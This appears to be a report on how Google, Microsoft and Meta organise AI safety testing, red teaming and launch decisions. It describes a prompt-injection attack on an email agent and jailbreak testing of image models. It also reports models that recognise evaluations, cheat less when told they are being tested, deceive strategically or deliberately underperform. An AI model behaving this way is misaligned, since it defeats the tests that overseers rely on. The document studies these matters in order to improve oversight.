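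The testers who wrote the report work in the same laboratory as the developers, under the same executive. Google had the same arrangement between 2024 and 2026, and the EU's Code of Practice is meant to prevent it. Meta does describe further "lines of defense", including an internal governance function that periodically reviews risk management. How much these add depends on whether the governance function can examine the laboratory's judgement about a model or only its paperwork.

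Meta has kept the testing team going, and its members also signed Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. In June 2026 the laboratory was also hiring three founders of Virtue AI, which makes security tools for AI, and several of their colleagues, as Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). They had left by early October. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. The Korean journalist Jeon (2026), summarising the story for the news site iNews24, added that the spokesperson blamed a clash of working styles and said the laboratory was still working on safety, alignment and risk. There is no public evidence that the two sides fell out over a safety finding.

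### The three companies compared

The table covers the most capable models, about which the companies publish the most. "Not stated" means that a company does not address the point in its published account of its governance, though it may well have settled it internally.

| | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Responsibility team moved from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs in 2026; its new head is not stated | Champions and division leads serve under product executives; the Office of Responsible AI is separate, and its head's superior is not stated | Director of Alignment and Risk serves under the Chief AI Officer, who reports to the chief executive |
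| Decision right | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves releases; the responsibility team's own power is not stated | Executive officers or their delegates approve; their names are not stated | Chief AI Officer approves; accounts of the director's power conflict |
| Access to unreleased models | Google tests throughout development; what the relocated team can see is not stated | Tests run from early training to deployment; which team runs them is not stated | Testers get unfinished versions and one without safety training |
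| Route to the board | Some directors sit on the AGI Futures Council; a route for testers' findings is not stated | Responsible AI leaders regularly meet a board committee | Board oversees product and regulatory compliance; a direct line for the director is not stated |

Meta documents the best access for its testers, who also work closest to the developers. Microsoft has the clearest route to the board, but the published account doesn't say that Crampton can take a disputed launch to the directors over an executive's objection. Crampton might need the right to do so only once in several years, but executives who knew about it might take the office's objections more seriously the rest of the time.

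### What interviews show about position and influence

Most of the evidence on whether people in these posts get their way comes from interviews, including three widely cited studies.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley companies whom they call "ethics owners". In corporate speech, owning a project means being responsible for getting it done across several departments, usually without authority over any of them. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs that their companies took for granted: that clever engineers can settle ethical questions for themselves, that the right tool or procedure will fix most problems, and that a company can be only as ethical as the market allows. An ethics owner worried about wrong doses for toddlers could work within these beliefs, since a checked table of doses is a tool and poisonings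 would hurt the business. One worried about a harm that costs the company nothing would have a much harder time.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues interviewed a broader sample of 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. They sorted the answers into what was common, what was starting to appear and what people hoped for. It was common for companies to act only under outside pressure, especially bad press, and for nobody to be clearly accountable for the results. Companies' performance measures often worked against the practitioners by rewarding other things.

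Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, drew on 25 interviews, mainly with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that policies, daily practice and outcomes were disconnected, so a company could publish principles and appoint staff without changing its products much. Interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations that prioritised product launches, and to justify work whose benefits are hard to measure. They also lost knowledge and personal contacts they relied on because of frequent reorganisations. These conditions made it personally risky to raise a problem, especially for people from marginalised groups.

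Reorganisations can disrupt escalation because a tester with no power to stop a launch needs to know which manager will listen, and that knowledge can quickly become out of date. Google has moved its responsibility teams five times since 2021. At Microsoft, the members of Ethics and Society who remained after the first cut said they were too few to carry out their plans.

A newer review by Deng and colleagues suggests that lone advocates are no longer typical of large companies, though responsible AI work still gets low priority and meets pushback. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* describes product managers who left the subject to another team, which shows that indifference can come from having specialists as well as from lacking them.

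Interviews can show how something happens, but they are a poor way to measure how often it happens. If 20 of 25 interviewees said a manager had dismissed a concern, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, even if the researchers had picked those people at random. But they did not pick at random, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, while people who fear for their jobs may be less willing. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

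Researchers also generally have to hide their interviewees' employers, so a reader cannot check whether people at a company organised like Microsoft have more influence than people at one organised like Meta. Even if the employers were named, it would be hard to tell whether a team's position gave it influence, because an executive who already cares about safety may both give the team a good position and listen to it. Finally, an interviewee can report that a manager rejected a warning but often cannot know why, and some of those rejections must have been correct.

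### Central teams and embedded staff

The main argument for embedding responsible AI staff in product groups is that they can suggest changes early. An engineer who joins the health chatbot's team in its first week can suggest taking doses from a checked table before anyone has written the code. A central reviewer may first see the chatbot two weeks before launch, when the same change would cause a delay. Embedded staff also know which parts of the design are fragile.

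Working so closely with a product team gives embedded engineers a conflict of loyalty. Their manager sets their pay and wants the product released, and their friends have worked weekends on it. An embedded engineer may stop asking awkward questions without being told to, or may spend more and more time on ordinary engineering because the team needs it that month. Each engineer also sees only one product, so if the same dosing error occurs in a chatbot and in a pharmacy assistant built by another division, each group may treat it as a minor fault confined to its own product.

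A central team can notice that the two errors have a common cause. It can apply one standard to both products, employ specialists whom no single group could afford, and send a senior person to argue with a vice president. Its members can also say no to a product head with less harm to their careers, or none.

When a central team fails, it is usually because it gets involved too late and knows too little about the product, so product teams come to see it as a hurdle. A central team is also easy to cut. Microsoft could eliminate Ethics and Society in one video call because it was a single team, whereas removing every champion would require negotiating with every division.

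Executives who break up a central team nearly always say they want its members closer to the work. Google gave this reason in 2024, as Microsoft and Meta had before it. OpenAI made a similar change that year to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI more capable than people. After the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Aaron Holmes, a reporter at The Information, thought critics had good reason for doubt, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman.

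The companies may be sincere about their reason, and the argument about time is a good one. Their explanation would be more convincing if they published how many of the people they moved still test for harm a year later, who sets those people's pay, and whether they can take a finding to someone outside the product group. Without this information, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is embedding its safety staff or quietly giving up the work.

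Neither arrangement gives anyone the power to stop a launch, and the interviews suggest that this is a larger problem than where the staff sit in the company. For most products, a mixture of the two seems better than either alone, with embedded staff preventing problems early and central testers rechecking the dangerous cases. A company could reduce embedded staff's conflict of loyalty by having the central office help decide their pay and promotion.

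Microsoft describes a mixture of this kind, in which a central team red-teams high-risk products. The weak point is how products are sorted by risk. Employees now answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software uses the answers to assign the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft added quality checks to this process in the past year. If the chatbot's developers describe it as a source of general wellness tips and nobody checks, the central testers may never ask it about paracetamol.

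## How a routine safety assessment is run

A safety assessment is a planned examination of a model or product for specified harms, and it ends in a written result. The product team describes what it has built, testers look for harmful behaviour, engineers add safeguards, and the testers check again. The result then goes to whoever decides on the release.

### A template from 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) provided an early public template for this work. It describes an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). Eight of its nine authors worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The paper illustrates the method with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens families for child abuse.

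In the scoping stage, the product team hands over its plans and a statement of the principles the product should meet. Auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, but do little work on the system itself. They then map the project by interviewing engineers, recording who contributed what, and starting a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences. For instance, the smile detector might not work for people who smile differently because of autism or cultural custom.

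Next, the auditors collect documents ("artifacts") about the model and its training data, and sometimes make the product team write the missing ones. Only about 22% of the faces in the smile detector's data belong to people over 46, which suggests testing how well it works for that group. In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, and they rank each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, the auditors and engineers agree on a plan to fix the problems, and the auditors write a report.

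Raji and colleagues treated stopping a project as a normal outcome of an audit. In their examples, the company could go ahead with the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces and asking customers to opt in. It might cancel the child abuse tool, because a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child dead. They did not cover how a company should choose which systems to audit. They expected engineers to ask how good a result has to be, but could only suggest that the field develop limits like those in safety engineering.

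*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) says an audit must be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", with one team leading it from start to finish. Large companies in 2026 release far too many AI products to audit each one this way. Software sorts products by risk, product teams run many of the tests, and central specialists concentrate on the dangerous cases. Testing also continues after release. The table lists the usual steps, drawn mainly from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

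| Step | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | Facts about the product | Product team, with software to sort the answers | Requirements to meet and, for some products, a closer review |
| Listing the risks | The design and a catalogue of known harms | Product team, with specialists for sensitive products | Harms to test for |
| Automated tests | Many prompts and a rule for judging the answers | Product team and central testers | Failure rates |
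| Red teaming | A working model or product | Central red team and outside experts | Examples of harmful behaviour |
| Safeguards | Failures from the tests | Engineers | Filters, a changed model or limits on use |
| Retesting | The changed product | Testers | New failure rates and remaining weaknesses |
| Written result | Evidence from every step | Product and assessment teams | A record for the launch review |

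### Intake and triage

At Microsoft, a team first works out whether it is building a model, a platform that others build on, or an application. Each kind has core requirements. Extra requirements apply in some situations, such as when the team is building AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with some independence, or chatbots that hold long personal conversations.

Raji and colleagues warned that yes-or-no questions can turn a design checklist into box-ticking, and advised asking engineers to describe how they had assessed a risk. The advice seems just as good for the short questionnaire that Microsoft uses to assign requirements. A developer who answers "no" to a question about medical use may never have thought of parents asking about doses. If the developer had to describe a typical user's day instead, a reviewer might notice that parents could ask such questions.

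Some answers send a product to the Sensitive Uses review, a closer look at AI with a high impact on people. Microsoft applies it when foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have consequences for someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with software that raises safety alerts in a factory
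- restrict or undermine human rights, as with cameras and image recognition in public places that could limit the right to assemble

The hypothetical health chatbot meets the injury criterion because a tenfold dose of paracetamol can kill a child. The criterion also covers foreseeable misuse, so the chatbot would need the review even if its developers stated in the small print that parents should not ask about doses. The same language model might not need this review in an app that writes birthday poems.

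### Listing the risks

Testers need to know what to look for, so Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks in areas such as security, privacy, and psychological and social harm. It links the catalogue to how the company builds and uses AI. For agents, engineers also do threat modelling, where they work out how an attacker could abuse each part of a system. For example, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory or trick the agent into using permissions it should not have.

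Microsoft's Copilot Health is a real product similar to the invented chatbot. It answers health questions using people's medical records and data from devices such as smartwatches, and Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that answers might not be based on credible sources and that users might leave out important information. For example, a person with a sore calf might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot.

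To address the two named risks, the team used a published framework for judging health sources and designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped to evaluate it, along with members of the public. But a chatbot could use an excellent source, ask for the child's weight and still misplace the decimal point. Microsoft's broader tests of accuracy might well catch that error, but a tester looking only for the two named risks would have no reason to check for it.

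### Automated tests and red teaming

In an automated test, software sends a system many prompts and judges the answers, often with a second AI model. This produces a failure rate that testers can compare across versions. Microsoft has released an open-source framework, ASSERT, that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests. For the health chatbot, doctors might specify that it must never recommend more than the maximum dose for a child's weight. Software would then generate questions about many drugs and ages.

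The judge can be wrong, however. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming measures and in tests where one AI system assesses another, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. A report that only 5% of attacks succeeded, for instance, could mean that the system is robust or that the attacks were weak.

Red teams look for failures that nobody has scripted. Members of Google's Content Adversarial Red Team imagine how malicious people would misuse a product, then try it with text, sound, images and video. Automated attacks extend their work, and a separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of system. Microsoft used its central AI Red Team and also worked with ten outside firms with general experience of AI risk, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber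 weapons.

Automated tests and red teams would reveal different things about the chatbot. An automated test might show that one dose in 50 is wrong. A red teamer might discover that the chatbot gets the dose wrong nearly every time a parent gives the child's weight in pounds. The engineers would then know where to look, but not how many parents will use pounds.

### Safeguards, retesting and the written result

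Engineers can remove harmful material from the training data, block dangerous requests and answers, give the model standing instructions or restrict what the product can do. Most safeguards have drawbacks. A filter that blocked every question mentioning a drug would prevent the dose error but also make a health chatbot nearly useless.

Testers then retest the changed product. They need new prompts as well as the old ones, because the engineers may have fixed only the failures they saw. A chatbot that now gives the right dose of paracetamol may still get ibuprofen wrong. A good written report includes what the testers tried, how often the system failed before and after the safeguards, and what they had no time to test.

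### Two image generators

Microsoft has published an unusually full account of how it assessed its text-to-image models MAI-Image-1, released in autumn 2025, and MAI-Image-2, released the following spring. The developers concentrated on three key risks: explicit violence, nudity and child safety. These did not include the imitation of living artists, which Microsoft's former Ethics and Society team had warned about in an earlier image tool.

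Microsoft first filtered violent and sexually exploitative images out of the training data to make the models less able to generate such images. It then tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps.

1. Testers used the raw model with no outside filters. They sent it harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. It produced some harmful images, so the testers knew what the filters would have to catch.
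2. The team switched on filters for both the user's words and the finished picture. Another program rewrote each request before the model received it, which further reduced the risk. The filters worked well overall but missed some borderline cases.
3. Testers ran Microsoft's own collections of hostile prompts with the filters on. A small group of pictures needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous. The team added more detectors to deal with such cases.
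4. They repeated the exercise on a public benchmark. The improved filters blocked more images, and the ones that still got through were highly ambiguous.
5. A review of child safety found that the model sometimes drew children whom nobody had explicitly asked for. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could do it. The team made the filter more sensitive, and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures too.

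The last step required a value judgement as well as a technical adjustment. Such a filter typically scores each request or picture and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous pictures but also more harmless ones, and no test can determine how many harmless pictures, such as those of birthday parties, should be blocked to stop one image of abuse. Microsoft was surely right to favour caution, but it does not name the person who accepted the trade-off.

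MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. By then the developers had built their own platform to generate test cases on a larger scale. People also reviewed more than 2,000 of the model's images and found very few that might be harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying and holding a toy. These appeared at random, not in response to any particular kind of request. The filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the team rated the model's risk as low.

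Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes how a red team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, both before and after the developers added safeguards. The attacks ranged from plain requests to advanced techniques. The team reported each weakness to the developers, who tried to fix it, and the team then tested the new version. The number of findings "decreased significantly" over several rounds, and most of those that remained took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

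So determined attackers could still get something harmful out of the model. That is compatible with a low risk rating for ordinary use, but the risk from deliberate misuse is harder to judge because Microsoft does not say how many findings there were or describe those that remain. A significant fall could be from 1,000 to 100 or from 20 to two. Training ended in March 2026 and the model became public on 19 March, so the testers had the finished version for less than three weeks before then.

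Microsoft tested the model further as it went into products, so it evidently did not treat the model's low rating as proof that each product was safe. Before offering the model on Foundry, a platform for developers, Microsoft evaluated it centrally and added safeguards, including stricter filtering of pictures involving children. When it put the models into consumer products such as Bing Image Creator, it also used automated judges to check finished pictures.

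This is Microsoft's own account, and every problem in it turns out to be manageable. A company is unlikely to showcase a bitter dispute. Microsoft's public reports can also be much less detailed. Its *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (September 2026) covers the safety results in one sentence, which describes performance as "broadly consistent with the prior model version". Unlike MAI-Image-2, this model can edit pictures that users upload, so people could try to use it on photographs of classmates or colleagues. Microsoft does not mention tests of such edits in the card. Its decision makers may have seen detailed results, but outsiders cannot check them.

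### When the system can act

Microsoft put Copilot Cowork, an agent in its office software, through a Sensitive Uses review because the agent can send emails and change calendars. The reviewers had to consider attacks by people other than the user. For example, a stranger could send an employee an email with hidden instructions to forward confidential files, and Cowork might follow them when it read the message. A filter on the employee's own requests would not catch this kind of attack, which is called cross-prompt injection.

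The product team therefore tested whether Cowork resisted such attacks and stuck to its task, as well as whether it produced harmful text. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" without giving a figure or saying what it was higher than. Cowork can reach only what its user can reach, and it flags suspected attacks. It also asks before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. This means an employee who tells Cowork to answer all routine emails may have approved a damaging reply in advance.

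Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will still make a mistake in about 2% of 20-step tasks. Testing agents on the live internet could hurt real people, so Google has built a sandbox, a closed imitation of online services where agents can't cause damage outside it. Google is also introducing monitoring agents that record what the tested agent does and check whether it follows the rules.

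### What the companies count

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases alongside its nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews. It has processed over 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019, so roughly a quarter came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or other forms of autonomy, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as in 2024. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

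The counts don't show that Google did more than three times as much red teaming, because an exercise could take an afternoon and an operation several weeks. Microsoft's count of 2,500 is also a little unclear, because one passage describes these as cases that teams submitted for guidance and another as releases that the company assessed.

The figures suggest that much depends on triage. Even if each of 100 red-team operations had covered a different product, they would have reached only about 4% of 2,500 products. This may be a sensible use of scarce experts if the intake questions pick out the right ones.

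All these numbers count activity, so they don't show whether the reviewers changed any releases. A rise could come from greater care or from more products. The number of releases that reviewers changed, delayed or stopped would be far more informative, though it too would need interpreting. A company that stops very few releases may have timid reviewers, or its product teams may drop their worst ideas before submitting them.

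### What a clean test proves

If testers send a system 2,000 prompts and see no harmful output, they have good evidence that such output is not common. If one output in 100 were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 prompts would be about two in a billion.

Rare harms are much easier to miss. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 outputs, the chance that 2,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. For the chatbot's remaining dose error, which occurs once in 2,000 answers, the chance is about 37%.

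When no test fails, testers can also estimate how high the true failure rate might be. A rate of 0.15% would produce no failures in 2,000 tests only about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.15%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit. For a product with ten million outputs, that means up to 15,000 harmful ones. The true number could be zero, but lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

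Reviewers checked a sample of about this size, more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2, and found a few doubtful ones. Their review suggests that harmful pictures were uncommon when people used the model in similar ways, but it could not show that such pictures would be extremely rare among millions.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, so real tests usually prove less than it suggests. If the 2,000 tests are 200 prompts tried ten times each, the upper limit could be closer to 1.5%. If 5% of parents write to the chatbot in Spanish and one in 50 of them gets a dangerous dose, the overall rate is one in 1,000, but testers who write only in English will never see the error. An automated judge that misses half of all harmful answers has the same effect as halving the number of tests.

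Hostile users increase the risk further because they are searching for a failure. Someone who tries 1,000 times to trigger a harm with a rate of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of success, even without learning from the refusals. Most attackers do learn, and they share what works. The remaining attacks on MAI-Image-2 took moderate to high effort, but this is only partly reassuring because the next person may just have to copy the prompt.

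### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. In testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use, and all did much better than chance.

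A model's suspicion that it is being tested can shift results in either direction. In a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

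Testers therefore cannot correct for suspicion by lowering every good score a little. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use, but a company can measure that gap for a new product only after people start using it.

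## How results become a launch decision

A safety assessment's effect on a launch depends on how much of the evidence the decision makers see and on whether the launch goes ahead if they do nothing.

### Google's launch reviews

Google reviews models and applications separately. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models such as Gemini. There are far more applications, so Google reviews them using launch-management software, central risk reviews by experts, and several application forums.

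A health chatbot built on Gemini would go through both systems, and both could miss a dosing error. The model forum might see a good average score for medical accuracy and reasonably leave checking doses to the chatbot's reviewers. Those reviewers might then assume the model is accurate because the forum had approved it.

At Google, executives with expertise in responsible AI decide whether to launch a product after weighing test results, safeguards and risks, according to the company's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). Some launch requirements are easy to check. An application that generates pictures or sound must include a reliable way to trace its output, such as Google's SynthID watermark, and one open to minors may need parental supervision. Deciding whether a remaining risk is small enough takes judgement, so it matters who decides. In its description of the Launch Review forum,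 Google does not name the members or explain how they settle disagreements.

A body like this can approve a release, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. In the chatbot's case, a condition might be to launch with dosing answers switched off. Conditions appeal to both sides because the product team keeps its launch date and the reviewers remove the worst danger. But someone has to check later that the team is still meeting the conditions, particularly when users start asking for the missing feature.

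Google attached a condition of this kind to Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it said it would withhold the model, its most powerful at the time, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reports that selected cyber defenders and partners got access first, and that the public had to wait for more safety and performance tests. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

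The delay gave defenders a 13-day head start on attackers, which helps if the model is good at finding security holes. It is less clear whether the extra tests could have changed the outcome. If Google had already set the October date, the tests were more a final check than a basis for deciding whether to launch.

### How a test score leads to action

Google has written down in advance how it will respond to worrying results on a few extreme dangers. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, covers AI that helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers AI that manipulates people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, speeds up AI research or escapes human control.

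Google sets the Critical Capability Level for each danger by working out how a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need. For example, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if its help to attackers would add expected harm on a severe scale. In April Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. So far they apply to weapons and loss of control.

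The procedure for a new frontier model has five main steps.

1. Before the first external release, testers run "early warning evaluations" based on specific threats. They give the model tools and extra computing power, because an attacker would do the same.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold. Google sets it below the critical level, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches that level between two assessments.
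3. If the model crosses the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may raise the alert threshold instead.
4. If the model has reached a critical level, its developers must add safeguards and assess the residual risk. They also need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.
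5. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the residual risk. Google may not release the model externally until it does.

When a model reaches a critical level, this also affects how Google should protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The recommended protection is stronger for a model that can fully automate the work of an AI research team than for one that helps with cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, lists tighter security against misuse and the tracked levels as the update's two main changes.

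The main strength of this system is that Google chose the levels before it knew how the next model would score, so an executive can't easily dismiss a result in launch week. But Google has left much more room for judgement in the last step. It does not define acceptable risk numerically, and it says that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Google may consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If so, it can argue that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, since holding back would cost it money and protect hardly anyone, but if every company reasons this way, the most careless one sets the safety standard for the rest.

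Google also does not name the people who accept the risk. Its governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but no specific body. The February 2025 version had listed several councils. Outsiders therefore know that someone must accept the risk, but not whether that person is also responsible for meeting the launch date.

If a model reaches none of the levels, Google deems its severe risks acceptable without a safety case. The whole procedure therefore depends on the tests in the first step. Later versions of a model need the full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google may have to make that judgement often. It released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced as its strongest model yet,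 15 days after opening Argon to the public.

### The Gemini 3 Pro decision

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes what happened when a model crossed an alert threshold. The report predates the current version of the framework, but alert thresholds worked in much the same way then.

Testers gave Gemini 3 Pro 12 cybersecurity problems, each hard enough to require an experienced professional's skill. A problem might be to write a program that exploits a known weakness. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the problem, and needed to succeed only once. It solved 11 of the 12, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. It solved two of the 11 by shortcuts the testers had not intended, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and cautiously counted both as solved.

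The score put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had also crossed. Google had expected the test to become too easy for its models and had prepared 13 harder challenges. Each simulated a full attack, in which the model had to explore a network, break in, look around and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level, kept its safeguards in place as a precaution and judged it acceptable to deploy.

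The conclusion was probably right, since a model that can't finish any realistic attack is unlikely to transform cybercrime. But it was based on what Google called preliminary results from a new test, which were weaker evidence than the results from the established test that had raised the alarm. A score of zero is also a poor measure of how close a model is to succeeding. A model that fails at the last stage of every attack gets the same score as one that fails at the start, although the first may be only a few months from success.

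According to the report, when Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it also labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards in case it has. Google could not at first rule this out for the biological and chemical abilities of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but did so after further analysis. Gemini 3 Pro did not even trigger the alert in that area, but the two results aren't fully comparable because Google had by then revised the framework to measure expected real-world harm more directly.

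Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally run into this, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding detection and at working out its own situation. It had solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests.

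That finding reached people with the expertise to judge it, but Google had no explicit rule for accepting or refusing this kind of risk, so they had to reason from scratch. In April 2026, Google partly filled this gap by adding a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Models that reach this level get regular risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google.

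By October Google was publishing far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. One part addresses whether Argon recognised tests of its weapons knowledge and deliberately did badly on them. Another reports that AI is automating some parts of AI research at Google, but that people remain involved and the work has not sped up significantly from end to end.

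### A serious finding two days before launch

Launch rules matter most when a finding comes late and nobody yet understands it. Suppose the health chatbot is due to launch on Thursday. On Tuesday a tester asks about paracetamol in Spanish, and three of 20 answers give ten times the safe dose. With so few tries, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. The engineers suspect a translation fault but need a week to be sure.

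At a company where a product launches unless someone blocks it, the tester has to find a person with the power to stop the launch and convince them before the launch date. If that person can't be reached in time, the product launches anyway. Even if they can be reached, the product head can correctly object that 20 test questions prove very little.

If a company requires sign-off before every launch, the product head has to convince the person who signs off that the chatbot is safe enough in Spanish. The tester can point out that 20 questions prove very little, which in this case is a reason to delay the launch.

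| | Launch unless someone blocks it | No launch without sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case | The tester, that the danger is serious | The product head, that the chatbot is safe enough |
| Effect of uncertainty | Favours the launch | Favours a delay |
| If nobody decides by Thursday | The chatbot goes public | The chatbot waits |
| Typical mistake | Releasing a dangerous product | Holding back a sound one |

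The two rules would often lead to the same decision if everyone knew the true error rate, but someone has to decide before it is known. Suppose a week's delay costs roughly $2 million, and launching with a real dosing fault would cost roughly $100 million in recalls and lawsuits, leaving aside that no sum makes up for a child's death. If a week is enough to find and fix the fault, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2%. A tester who could say only that a fault was 30% likely would have a very strong case for delay, but could easily lose the argument in a company that expects objectors to prove the danger.

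Most products do not need sign-off before launch. An app that writes birthday poems, for example, can do little harm, so waiting for approval would waste time. It makes more sense to require sign-off for dangerous products and let the others launch unless someone objects, provided the company correctly identifies which products are dangerous. Google's framework requires sign-off for models at its critical or tracked levels. The framework's public description does not make clear whether ordinary applications can launch without a review.

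A sign-off rule can also fail without anyone repealing it. The signer may have approved the chatbot the day before the tester tried it in Spanish. Unless a serious new finding cancels that approval, the tester must again find someone who will block the launch. The same is true if the company treats a signer's silence after five days as consent. A signer who has refused twice this year may not feel able to refuse a third time, especially if the product head helps decide the signer's promotion.

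### Bard and the missing recommendation

Google released its Bard chatbot in March 2023, four months after OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed Google's executives. In April, The New York Times reported that two reviewers on Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team had recommended against the release. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai removed the recommendation from the reviewers' risk assessment and played down the severity of the risks.

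Bloomberg reported the same month that when one employee asked Bard how to land a plane, its advice would have led to a crash. Another employee thought its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that, after ChatGPT's release, Gennai had told the team some compromises might be necessary to get products out faster.

Gennai disputed the account, telling the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should proceed. Gennai also reported correcting inaccurate assumptions in the document and adding further risks. In a statement to Bloomberg, Gennai said senior leaders in product, research and business then received the analysis and chose a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

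The two sides disagree about whether the edited document was milder than the original, but Gennai's explanation suggests that she did remove the recommendation, which matters more. Senior leaders may have read a longer list of risks without learning that the people who had studied the chatbot most closely wanted to stop it. The recommendation would also have shown them how worried the reviewers were. Gennai could have left it in and written her disagreement underneath. The leaders might still have launched Bard, and a limited release with warnings may have been a reasonable response to the concern, but they would have known about the reviewers' objection when they decided.

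Google used the same label two years later. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing the safety report it had promised governments. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. The case shows that the word "experimental" is useful to a company that wants to release a model before the paperwork is ready. The dispute was about publication, so it is not evidence that the internal review was weak.

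### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a then-unreleased version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval.

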